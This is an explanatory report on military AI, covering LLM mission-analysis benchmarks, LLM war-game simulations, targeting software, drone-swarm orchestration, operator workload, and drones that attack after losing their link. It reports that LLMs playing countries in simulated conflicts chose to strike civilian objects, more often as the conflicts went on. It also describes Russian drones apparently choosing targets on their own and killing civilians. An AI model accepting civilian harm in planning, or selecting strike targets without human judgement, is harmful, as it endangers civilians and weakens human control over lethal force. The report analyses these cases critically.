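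*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the early stage of planning in which staff read everything they have and define the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Military planners wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and listed 1,257 things that a good analysis should contain or avoid. Like real documents, some were incomplete or contradicted one another. Each model had to write a brief of up to 3,000 words.

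The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. The models included 58 per cent of the points that a single document stated, 49 per cent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 per cent of those that they had to infer because no document stated them. They were good at listing the constraints on an operation but poor at working out what a commander would still need to know before deciding. Having a model reason more before answering made no consistent difference.

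About 60 per cent of the missed points were absent from the brief. In one scenario, a table named seven partner governments. One model cited the table three times but wrote only "willing regional partners", so the brief didn't show which governments to ask for the use of their airfields. Such gaps are hard to catch because every sentence in the brief can be true. An officer would have to read the original documents to notice them, and the brief was meant to spare them that work.

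The experts had also listed possible mistakes in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and the models made about four of them per brief. In the launcher example, a summary might turn "possible launcher, one source" into "launcher". An officer who read only the summary would then approve the strike with more confidence than the evidence supports.

Nobody knows how well a human staff would do on this test. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, since a planning team takes a week or more to write one. Another LLM graded the briefs. It agreed with the majority of four human planners on 78 per cent of a sample of items, but the planners often disagreed among themselves. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, one of the companies behind Thunderforge, so they have a stake in this market, but the firm has released the briefs and grades for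 others to check.

An LLM also has to weigh targets against civilian harm, without a visible formula. Drinkall tested this by having three models play countries in 90 simulated conflicts. All three chose to attack some civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models chose more harmful attacks as the conflicts went on, and the average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

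These were ordinary commercial models that newer ones have since overtaken, and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how a military version would behave. The difference between the models is more informative than the exact rates. A lawyer can find the limit on civilian harm in the assignment formula and ask who set it, but an LLM that drafts a course of action has no such number to inspect. A unit that switches models may therefore change how much harm its draft plans accept without anyone deciding to.

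### Twenty people against two thousand

In the best-known claim about MSS, Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the American targeting cell for urgent strikes in the Iraq War, a cell many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used roughly 20 staff, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000.

The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that began in 2020 around a table in the basement of its headquarters. The exercises start with simple simulations and end with units firing live ammunition at practice targets. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on an edition that began in the week of 30 March 2026.

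Probasco's team interviewed unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one exercise. She does not define "performance" in the comparison, so it could mean targets per day, time from detection to strike, or something else. The Iraq cell also faced a real enemy, while the corps attacked targets on a range. The figure of 20 includes only the people in the cell and leaves out the programmers from at least 21 companies who worked on the software.

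Needing fewer staff may well be an achievement, even if the true ratio is far below a hundred to one. But a smaller staff doesn't show how many strikes would hit the wrong target, and an exercise with practice targets can't measure harm to civilians.

The claim has also become broader as it has been repeated. At a Palantir conference in March 2026, a company engineer said that 20 people could now do work that once took about 2,000 intelligence analysts. *Войну вписывают в единый интерфейс* ("War is being fitted into a single interface"), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, notes that this has not been independently confirmed. Probasco made a narrower comparison, between the total staff of two targeting cells rather than intelligence analysts in general.

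According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. That is one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people split the work equally and each decision needed only one person, they would each have 72 seconds per decision. Dismissing an obvious farm lorry takes less time than that, but approving a strike near a village could take far more.

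### From approval to release

Palantir says its software can now also do most of the work of getting a strike order to the weapon after a target is approved. In *Special Report*, a 2026 article for the defence publication Janes, Rozouvan describes an example that a Palantir representative gave her. Once a person has approved a target, the software sends it over Link 16, a military radio data link, directly to the computer that controls an aircraft's weapons. The pilot then only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved a target and passed it on by phone or tablet.

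The account is based on conversations with the company, which has an interest in making the product sound capable. The representative described it as an automated strike "that works", but this doesn't establish that any force has used it in combat. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told Rozouvan that a human remains in the loop and that the military can decide, within the law, how much of the targeting to automate.

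It's less clear what the humans in this sequence are deciding. If the soldier with the tablet can see the truck, they may know more about it than anyone at headquarters, such as that the "launch tube" is a bundle of irrigation pipes. But they may not know that the building behind the truck is on the no-strike list, or that another unit is about to attack the same truck.

An officer who picks the weapon has a real choice only if the screen shows the expected damage as well as time, distance and fuel.

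The pilot's decision depends on what the pilot can see. A pilot who can see the truck on camera might notice a family car pulling up beside it and hold fire. If the truck is 60 kilometres away behind a ridge, the pilot has little more than a set of coordinates. They can check that the aircraft is in position and that nobody has called off the strike. They are free to refuse, but they will rarely have grounds to, because they can't tell whether the truck is a launcher.

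Each person may also assume that someone else has checked the target. The soldier expects headquarters to know what is on the no-strike list, headquarters expects the soldier to have identified the truck, and the pilot trusts both of them. A unit could test its checks during an exercise by secretly adding a farm lorry to the approved targets and seeing who, if anyone, stops the strike.

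## Directing many drones through one operator

Ukrainian units use one operator for each drone. American commanders can't spare enough troops to do the same, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, so the Pentagon wants software that lets one person direct a group. People tend to call any large group of drones a swarm, although these groups can work in very different ways.

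When a hundred pilots each fly a drone at the same trench, the pilots coordinate the attack. A preplanned group needs far fewer people. In an aerial light show, each drone follows a prewritten route, and TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* notes that such displays would not hold up under hostile conditions. The US Navy's LOCUST drones also flew choreographed manoeuvres. Drones form a swarm in the strict sense when they divide the work among themselves and divide it again when something changes.

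Separately piloted drones, preplanned groups and swarms respond differently to the loss of a drone. Suppose ten drones are each searching one strip of a wood, and one crashes. If each has its own pilot, somebody has to notice the gap and ask another pilot to cover it. In a preplanned group, the other nine keep to their routes and the strip goes unsearched. In a swarm, another drone takes over the strip without anyone asking.

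By TechRadar's definition, a military swarm must also have no single point of failure. Many systems called swarms would not qualify. Northrop Grumman engineers built one such system for a Pentagon research programme, and nobody can command the group if its central tactics program fails. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) concede in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that "multi-robot system" describes the system more accurately.

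### From an instruction to a flight plan

An orchestrator turns one instruction into tasks for many vehicles in several steps. Suppose an operator with four drones says, "Search the wood for launchers, keep one drone over the road, and stay south of the river."

The software first turns the speech into text, then the text into goals and constraints. One goal is to search an area on the map for a type of vehicle, and another is to keep the road in view. One constraint is that no drone may cross the river. The instruction doesn't specify which of two roads the operator meant, how long the search should last, or what the drones should do if they find a launcher, so the software has to ask about these details or fill them in.

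Military commands are often incomplete because the people who receive them know the context. One sample command in the Pentagon's guidance to companies tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). Someone must already have drawn that line and defined what counts as a threat. The command also specifies when the vehicles should stop waiting, but not what they should do next.

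Next, the software checks the plan with the operator. Showing what the software added to the instructions is more useful than repeating the operator's words, which only confirms that it recognized them correctly. For example, the software can highlight the eastern road on the map and display "if launcher found: report, do not attack". The operator can then see if the software has chosen the wrong road before any drone takes off.

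The software then splits the goals into tasks, in this case three search areas and one post above the road, and assigns each task to a drone. Once the drones are flying, it monitors them and changes the plan when a battery runs low or a drone crashes. If the drone above the road fails, the orchestrator could move one from the search, but the operator did not specify which job matters more. Checking every such change with the operator takes up the time the orchestrator should save, but if it never checks, it may carry out a plan that the operator would not have approved.

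The Pentagon's guidance leans towards asking the operator fewer questions, partly because jamming may make it impossible to ask. It also requires the display to show communications and autonomous behaviour realistically, "preventing false assumptions of control". A map that showed a drone's last reported position as if it were live would create such an assumption. The operator might order the drone to turn back and not realise that the order never arrived.

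Scout AI, a Californian start-up, sells an orchestrator called Fury that follows much the same sequence. According to NextGen Defense, Fury interprets a spoken order, verifies the plan, assigns roles, tracks progress and adjusts the tasks. Scout AI (2026) released a promotional film of Fury directing a ground vehicle and several drones, and said that nobody had scripted the run or steered the vehicles.

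### Dividing the work between drones

One central program can allocate the tasks, or the drones can do it among themselves. Suppose the northern, middle and southern parts of the wood need searching, and drones A, B and C have to do it. The table shows how many minutes each drone would need to reach each part.

| Drone | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 9 |
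| C | 6 | 5 | 4 |

A central program collects all nine numbers and compares the six possible ways to assign one drone to each part. The best plan sends A to the middle, B to the north and C to the south, for a total of 10 minutes' flying. A could get to the north fastest, but sending it there would leave B with a long flight to one of the other parts.

In an auction, each drone works out its own flying times and sends them to the others as bids, and the lowest bid wins. If the group auctions the north first, A wins with a bid of 2. C then wins the middle with 5, and B is left with the south at 9, for a total of 16 minutes. Under a better rule, each round accepts the lowest bid on any part still open. A again takes the north, C takes the south with 4, and B gets the middle at 7, for a total of 13. If the drones can also trade tasks, A and B swap and the total falls to 10, the same as under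 the central plan.

The central program finds the best plan at once, but it needs a connection to every drone and up-to-date figures from each. An auction needs more messages between the drones and may produce a worse plan, but it can continue when the drones can't reach headquarters. If C's battery fails, the others can bid for the south within seconds. But if messages go missing, two drones may both record themselves as the winner of the north while none searches the south.

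OFFSET, a swarm programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA until 2021, tried two ways of assigning tasks to vehicles. One of its two main teams used a central dispatcher, which picked vehicles that had the right equipment and were close to the task (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*). The Northrop Grumman team had its vehicles bid for tasks, and later tested a decentralised auction by a company called Heron Systems. The auction allowed a vehicle that had lost contact with the operator to keep taking on tasks through its neighbours.

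A swarm can also divide up a search without the user giving each drone a separate task. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a method, also tested at an OFFSET exercise, in which the user marks the regions that matter most. Each drone then keeps adjusting its path so that the time the group spends in each region matches those priorities. The user doesn't have to supervise the drones constantly, but would find it harder to predict where any one of them will be in five minutes.

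### How many drones one person can handle

Researchers who study robots and their operators call this number fan-out. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and on interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator needs to deal with it:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If each drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can handle five drones, attending to the other four while the first works alone.

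That assumes the drones need help in an orderly rotation. If both times vary randomly around the same averages, as standard queueing models assume, each of the five drones will wait about 19 seconds on average for the operator. A launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 260 metres in that time.

Early experiments found fairly low limits on how many robots one operator could usefully direct. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes simulated searches by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Taranta and colleagues cite later work that put the number between eight and twelve. In a newer study, *FleetScape* (2026), each inspection drone needed a person to launch it, redirect it or take manual control about once every 263 seconds. In a fleet of 15, the largest in the study, that comes to about one request every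 18 seconds, while taking manual control alone took about 38 seconds.

Grouping can raise the limit considerably. If an operator instructs ten drones at once, and each group needs 15 seconds of attention every 75 seconds, the operator can handle five groups, or 50 drones. But grouping saves time only on orders that all the drones in a group share, and the operator still has to deal with each drone's own problems. If each drone has one such problem every ten minutes, a group of ten will produce about one a minute.

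Requiring a person to judge each target separately also limits how quickly a swarm can strike. If each approval takes 15 seconds, an operator who does nothing else can approve at most 240 strikes an hour, whether the swarm has 50 drones or 5,000. If 1,000 drones each found a target at once, the last would wait more than four hours for approval. A commander who wanted faster strikes could add operators, shorten each approval, let one approval cover several targets, or drop the requirement. Only adding operators would keep the same amount of human attention on each strike.

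### The OFFSET trials and newer workload studies

OFFSET is the best-documented attempt to have one person direct a very large group of drones and ground robots outside a laboratory. Its last exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base. The small, cheap vehicles searched for printed codes representing hostile fighters, civilians, bombs and other objects.

In the team that Adams and colleagues studied, a "swarm commander" wearing a virtual-reality headset viewed a three-dimensional model of the town from above. The commander started phases of a prepared plan and added orders as information came in. Oregon State University compares this to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. Wearable sensors recorded signs of effort, and an algorithm used them to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds.

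The paper answers the question in its title with "Yes!". The algorithm classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. According to ZME Science, the overload often came from having to devise a new tactic or reconsider who should do what, more than from the number of robots. These moments may matter more than their number suggests, because a prepared plan can handle the routine parts of a mission but leaves the difficult decisions to the commander.

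The evidence has other limits. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system. The researchers had trained the workload algorithm on a different task, and they took the visual part of the estimate from a model instead of measuring it. Printed codes are much easier for a camera to recognise than a camouflaged launcher, and a Bluetooth signal stood in for a weapon.

The Northrop Grumman team had one operator directing 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator sketched areas and routes on a map and attached a tactic to each. One opening plan needed only nine tactics and 14 sketched marks to send out every available vehicle. But a separate commander decided what the swarm should do, an engineer dealt with faulty vehicles, and an operations officer led eight or nine people in the field. Counting everyone, there was about one person for every 13 or 14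 vehicles. Taranta and colleagues expect the field staff to become less necessary as the hardware improves.

This team mostly did reconnaissance, because position and sensor errors kept the ground robots from entering buildings reliably. Both teams showed that one person can send out more than a hundred vehicles and redirect them during a search, but neither tested whether that person could judge a hundred proposed attacks.

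Two laboratory studies examined group size more closely. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task harder as more of the robots became active, particularly in longer sessions. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested what happens when the number of drones changes, as it would if an enemy shot some down or reinforcements arrived. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload.

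When the group shrank by two drones, people tended to report at least as much effort as when it stayed the same size. Hunt and colleagues suspect that the strain of the larger group carries over. Accuracy barely changed when the group grew or shrank slightly, but it fell when the group grew by eight drones at once and rose when it shrank by eight. An operator who suddenly receives a second group of drones may therefore perform worst just when the new group needs instructions. However, the participants were online volunteers who only had to watch, and real software could flag a missing drone automatically. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to name a single group size that people can manage, because this depends heavily on the task and the controls.

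### The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon launched its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge on 13 January 2026, with up to $100 million in awards. The DIU runs it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to an earlier effort to buy thousands of drones quickly. Companies had until 25 January to apply, and those selected had to be ready for testing within ten days. Increasingly difficult rounds, which the Pentagon calls sprints, were to follow over about six months. A company that fails a sprint drops out, and no company can join after the first sprint. The DIU promised that companies that perform well would move straight to follow-on contracts.

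The aim is to let any member of the armed forces direct a mixed group of air, ground and sea vehicles in ordinary language. Breaking Defense expects voice to be among the hardest parts, since speech software still lags behind text software. But typing is a poor substitute, because troops under fire want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. TechRadar, citing Bloomberg, lists SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI among the competitors. Google withdrew, and OpenAI took only a limited role.

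On 19 November 2026 the department announced that it had "advanced" the programme. The announcement, carried by Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), named no winners and gave no scores. The department said it would publish the results when the challenge ended, although the original six months had passed in the summer. ExecutiveGov reported that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload. Workload figures from these tests would be valuable, especially if they came from ordinary troops and not from the software's developers, as in OFFSET.

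The official quoted in the announcement works for a new office responsible for unmanned systems. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* makes that office the single integrator for all the department's unmanned systems programmes. This could help an orchestrator direct drones from different makers, which it can do only if each drone accepts its commands.

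### Demonstrations and combat use

Companies already sell software that does different parts of this work. Anduril's Lattice merges sensor data into one picture and lets operators give autonomous systems high-level tasks, according to Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*. Shield AI's Hivemind runs on board the aircraft and flies it. Maritime Magazines lists Hivemind among the products that could support an orchestrator. Neither description indicates how many vehicles one person has directed with the software in combat.

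Auterion's software coordinated the drones in a Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge on 8 January 2026. A video of the experiment shows a leader drone and three followers hitting three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator says the leader "will identify what needs to be hit", but Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software.

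These accounts may be compatible. The operator could have marked the tanks in advance, so that the leader only had to find them again. But if the leader chose the tanks itself, the human's role was much smaller, and the group was closer to an autonomous weapon system. The video alone isn't enough to tell which happened, because the strikes would look the same either way.

The experiment was also small. The Pentagon has since invited companies to further Swarm Forge trials, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Seeks Proposals for Autonomous Drone Swarm Initiative*. Each company must fly at least four drones at once with limited or disrupted communications. The Pentagon wants packages ready to hand over to combat units within 90 days, which leaves little time to learn how a group of drones behaves in unusual situations.

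Ukrainian troops have used software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two others that carried bombs. Soldiers set the target area, and the drones determined when each would strike. The drones did divide the work in combat, but a person could still follow what each of the three was doing, so this is weak evidence about a group of a hundred. TechRadar judged in 2026 that swarming was not yet a dependable battlefield capability.

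### When a mistake spreads through the group

An orchestrator changes how mistakes are distributed, even if it doesn't make more of them. Suppose ten pilots receive an order by radio, and each has a 2 per cent chance of misunderstanding it. There is an 18 per cent chance that at least one drone goes to the wrong place, but almost no chance that all ten do. If one orchestrator passes the order to all ten drones and misreads it 2 per cent of the time, the average number of misdirected drones is the same, 0.2 per order. But each misreading sends all ten drones to the wrong place, and there is no other pilot who might notice the mistake.

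A misread order can also be hard to notice. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" in a grid reference, ten drones will fly in formation to the wrong village, and each will report that it is on course because it is following the plan it received. The operator's best chance to catch the mistake is the check before launch, provided the screen shows the destination on a map. A fixed boundary in the drones' own software would help too, since it would stop them even if the orchestrator had misinterpreted the order.

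Other failures occur even when every vehicle follows its instructions correctly. OFFSET's goal was to launch up to 250 vehicles from a small area, and they could get in one another's way. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) examines how vehicles blocked others from reaching their tasks. A route that is fine for one drone can be a bad choice when 50 others take it. Taranta and colleagues describe a cascade in which vehicles failed at their tasks, others had to take over those tasks, and the commander sometimes had to rethink the whole mission.

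Suppose each drone searching the wood has a rule to investigate the nearest unidentified vehicle. The rule works when one truck appears. But if six trucks appear at the northern edge at once, all four drones may fly there, including the one that was watching the road, and a launcher could then leave to the south unseen. Nobody ordered the drones to abandon the road, and the operator might not have predicted from reading the rule that they would.

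Testing can reveal some of these problems, but the Pentagon wants Swarm Forge drones that work in a "non-deterministic manner", so the same order may lead to different behaviour from one run to the next. A single successful run is therefore poor evidence of safety. If a group does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, there is about a 90 per cent chance that ten test runs will all go well. Testers would need about 300 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below one in a hundred, and the result would apply only to conditions like those tested.

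## What a weapon decides when the link is lost

An operator can correct a drone's course, refuse a target or call off an attack only while the drone receives their signal. Drones in Ukraine often lose that signal. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, attributes this to jammers, which both armies use to drown out radio signals with noise on the same frequencies. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones too.

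A distant drone can lose its link even without a jammer, because hills, buildings and the curve of the earth block radio waves. Over flat ground, an antenna five metres high can reach a drone at 100 metres' altitude from about 50 kilometres away. Once the drone dives to five metres, the range falls to about 18 kilometres. The link is therefore most likely to fail just before impact, when the drone is low and close to whatever any jammer is protecting. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, and in that time a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 150 metres.

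Some drones keep the link by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, but the cable's weight reduces their range and payload. Others relay signals through neighbouring drones. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Russia relied more on such relays after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. The alternative to keeping the link is to have the drone do more of the work itself. A drone that needs no link also sends no signal that could give away its operator's position.

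### From holding course to choosing a target

The least that software can take over is *holding course*. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise control that locks the drone's altitude, speed and direction so that it can fly through a jammed area. Longer flights also need a way to navigate without satellites. Ukrainian long-range drones compare camera images with stored satellite and terrain data, along routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. Russia's Geran attack drones now use stored terrain images too, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). A person still decides where the drone goes, but if the destination is a set of coordinates, the drone will hit whatever is there when it arrives.

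Software that *follows a locked target* takes over the final approach from the pilot. In a system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a truck on the video feed and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm tracks the truck while another flies the drone. The pilot chose the truck, but may be unable to call off the attack if the link fails. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 36 seconds to reach the truck, which is long enough for a bus to pull up beside it.

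Tracking software can follow a target without identifying it. Russia's cheap Molniya drone tracks a moving shape that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a tank or a car, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026).

*Finding a lost target again* is harder. If the truck drives under a bridge and two similar trucks come out, the software has to determine which one the pilot meant. It is still trying to carry out the pilot's choice if it compares them with a detailed record of the original, but if it accepts anything that looks like a truck, it is in effect choosing a new target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an arrangement in between, where an operator guides the drone to the target's area and the drone searches for the target by itself after losing contact.

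*Choosing from a permitted class* makes the drone an autonomous weapon system, because the operator specifies only a place and a type of target. The Ukrainian company ZIR System is working towards this, and its software can load a mission in which the drone finds and attacks targets within a specified zone without communication.

### What each limit does in one case

A commander who expects to lose contact with a drone can still set limits before launch. They can fix the area, the time window, the class of target, the number of attacks and what the drone does when the link fails.

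Suppose scouts report a launcher in a wood, and a unit sends one drone to search an area two kilometres square. At 9:59 three families drive into the wood to shelter, in a car, a minibus and a farm lorry. At 10:00 the drone loses contact, four minutes and nearly seven kilometres from the wood. At 10:01 another drone's camera shows the families. The commander wants to cancel the attack but can't reach the first drone. Its operator hasn't locked on to a target, because the wood is still far out of range.

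| Setting for a lost link | What the drone does | Effect on the families | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Turns back at 10:00 | No attack | The launcher may escape, and an armed drone has to find its way home |
| Loiter | Circles where it lost contact | No attack while it circles; the operator can cancel if the link comes back | The battery runs down, so the drone needs a second rule |
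| Abort | Disarms and comes down at a preset place | No attack | The unit loses the drone, and somebody may be at that place |
| Continue | Reaches the wood at 10:04 and searches | Depends on the other limits | Nobody can cancel |

The second rule matters a great deal for a loitering drone. If the rule is "continue", circling for ten minutes gives the link time to come back, but if the link stays down, the drone attacks at 10:14 and the families are in the same danger as before.

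If the drone continues, limiting the area it can attack protects the families only if they are outside that area, and they are inside the two-kilometre square. If the commander had allowed attacks only in the clearing where scouts saw the launcher, families parked 600 metres away would be much safer, but the drone would also be much less likely to hit a launcher that had moved that far.

A *time window* prevents the attack if it closes at 10:03, but not if it closes at 10:30. The commander chose the time before knowing about the families, so an early cut-off would save them only by luck. A better rule might measure the time from the last contact. A drone that may not attack more than three minutes after losing its link could never reach the wood before its permission to attack ran out.

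The *target class* matters most for the farm lorry. If the class is "trucks", the lorry is a permitted target, and the software would be working correctly if it attacked. If the class is "launchers", the software would attack the lorry only if it misidentified it. But a narrow class does not protect people near a correctly identified target, and the minibus could be parked beside the real launcher.

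A limit on the *number of attacks* makes no difference to a drone that destroys itself in its first attack. It matters if the drone carries several bombs or if the unit sends several drones. But drones that can't communicate with one another can't keep a shared count, so if the limit is one attack, six drones may each make one. The only reliable way to limit the total is to launch fewer drones.

If a commander set every drone to "return" or "abort" when it lost its link, the enemy could turn drones away simply by jamming them. If jamming cut the link on eight flights out of ten, eight of those ten drones would never attack. Both armies therefore have a strong reason to choose "continue", even though "return" and "abort" look like the obvious choices in this case.

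### Hit rates and scale

The best-known figures on how much onboard guidance helps come from CSIS. It reports that autonomous navigation, by which it mainly means guidance over the final approach, raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These figures come from interviews rather than a trial. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but the companies sell the technology, and people who work together may repeat the same estimate.

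CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, which fits only the cautious end of its own ranges. The midpoints, 15 and 75 per cent, would make it fivefold. But operators also told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without such guidance, and the software would not quite double that rate. The term "hit" is also fairly loose, since the drone will probably reach the tank but not necessarily the part where the armour is thinnest.

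Manufacturers' figures vary just as much. The Fourth Law says its module raises hit rates two to five times, according to Hindustan Times. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry ran a sensible test in which drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls, but Hindustan Times gives no success rate. A convincing comparison would send drones with and without the software against similar targets under the same jamming and count every launch, but no such comparison seems to be public.

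It is also hard to tell how many drones have this guidance. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it contracted. Breaking Defense reported an estimate of Ukraine's goal for 2025, which was to have guidance on at least half the drones it bought, or about a million. In one identifiable delivery, the company Auterion promised 33,000 guidance kits by the end of 2025 under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, according to Katsimon (2025), in *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones*.

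Ukraine counts its hits carefully, partly because units earn points for them that they can spend on equipment. *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (Military Times, 2026) gives 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits for 2025. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) shows the monthly total nearly doubling, from 105,800 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. Neither count separates AI-guided hits from the rest or includes misses, so a hit rate can't be calculated from them.

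The defence ministry said in September that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Without a starting number, it is unclear how common they are now. If 1 per cent of January's hits were AI-guided, a tenfold rise would bring them to about 10,600 a month, or 5 per cent of June's total. If January's share was 5 per cent, the same rise would bring them to about a quarter of June's total.

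Bondar cites reports that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and roughly 400 of the more expensive Lancets in September 2025. She writes that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic AI functions, so simple guidance after signal loss is probably common on the Russian side. She is more doubtful about the Lancet. Its maker publicised a strike on a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought the manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's.

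With most of this guidance, a person chooses the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones with machine-learning functions still generally needed an operator to identify the target. A year later, Valle's (2026) *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is driving the rise of AI drones in Ukraine") reported that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch.

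### Claims of fully autonomous attacks

Three claims go further, with evidence of varying strength. The least well supported concerns a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, apparently in 2024. *Украински AI* ("Ukrainian AI"), a Bulgarian summary of a New Scientist report, says that ten quadcopters flew to the front with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The claim rests on the word of the drones' manufacturer, who is building an autonomous interceptor battery and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous final targeting.

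The second concerns the V2U, a Russian drone that Bondar thinks is "likely" fully autonomous. The physical evidence is fairly good. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, while those from October and November had a powerful onboard computer and no means of communication, so an operator can't have chosen their targets in flight. But the most striking incident she describes happened earlier, in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. If those drones had modems like the ones recovered a month later, an operator could have redirected them.

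The best-documented case is the strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) investigated it for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to Hindustan Times' summary of the findings, Russian operators sent about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator.

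Investigators also found a small Nvidia computer in two of the drones. Its contents were not encrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the code that specified what the drone should look for. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the recognition code was readable. This evidence makes the case much stronger than video of the flight alone would. Similar attacks may be harder to prove in future, because Russia could encrypt its onboard software, as Ukrainian developers already do to stop the enemy copying theirs.

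The investigators and commanders are Ukrainian, and no one independent seems to have examined the wreckage. Still, the missing antennas and the readable code support the same conclusion. The drone's target is less certain. The code suggests propane tanks, and The Insider says the drone failed to steer around a building on the way. The software therefore probably chose the tanks but not the people it killed. They died because the drone flew badly, which can also happen with a human pilot.

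### Consent to a category

People who accept preset limits as human control argue that a commander can make the important judgements before launch. The commander may have hours to study the area, while a pilot has seconds to decide, a poor picture and sometimes a signal delay of two or three seconds. Armies already use weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells. Ukraine's defence ministry makes a more limited claim, that a human decides to use AI guidance.

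The objection is that agreeing to attack launchers isn't the same as judging an attack on a particular launcher. Its crew may be surrendering, or a minibus may be parked beside it, and approving the category doesn't take either fact into account. The artillery comparison also has a weakness, because a gunner chooses where the shell should land. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told the Times that "machines are making decisions to strike."

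Much of this disagreement depends on how fast the area can change. Suppose civilians enter a remote stretch of desert at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that some arrive within four minutes of the link failing is under 1 per cent, and within an hour about 10 per cent. On a road where refugees pass every half hour on average, those chances are 12 per cent and 86 per cent. With the same limits, a commander could have a good idea of the consequences in the desert and almost none on the road.

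A weapon can endanger civilians even when its limits are tight. The operators at Zaporizhzhia seem to have restricted the drone to propane tanks at a single petrol station. But the station was in a city and there were people nearby, so even a perfectly accurate strike could have killed civilians. A person watching the video might have seen them and turned the drone away, or attacked anyway.

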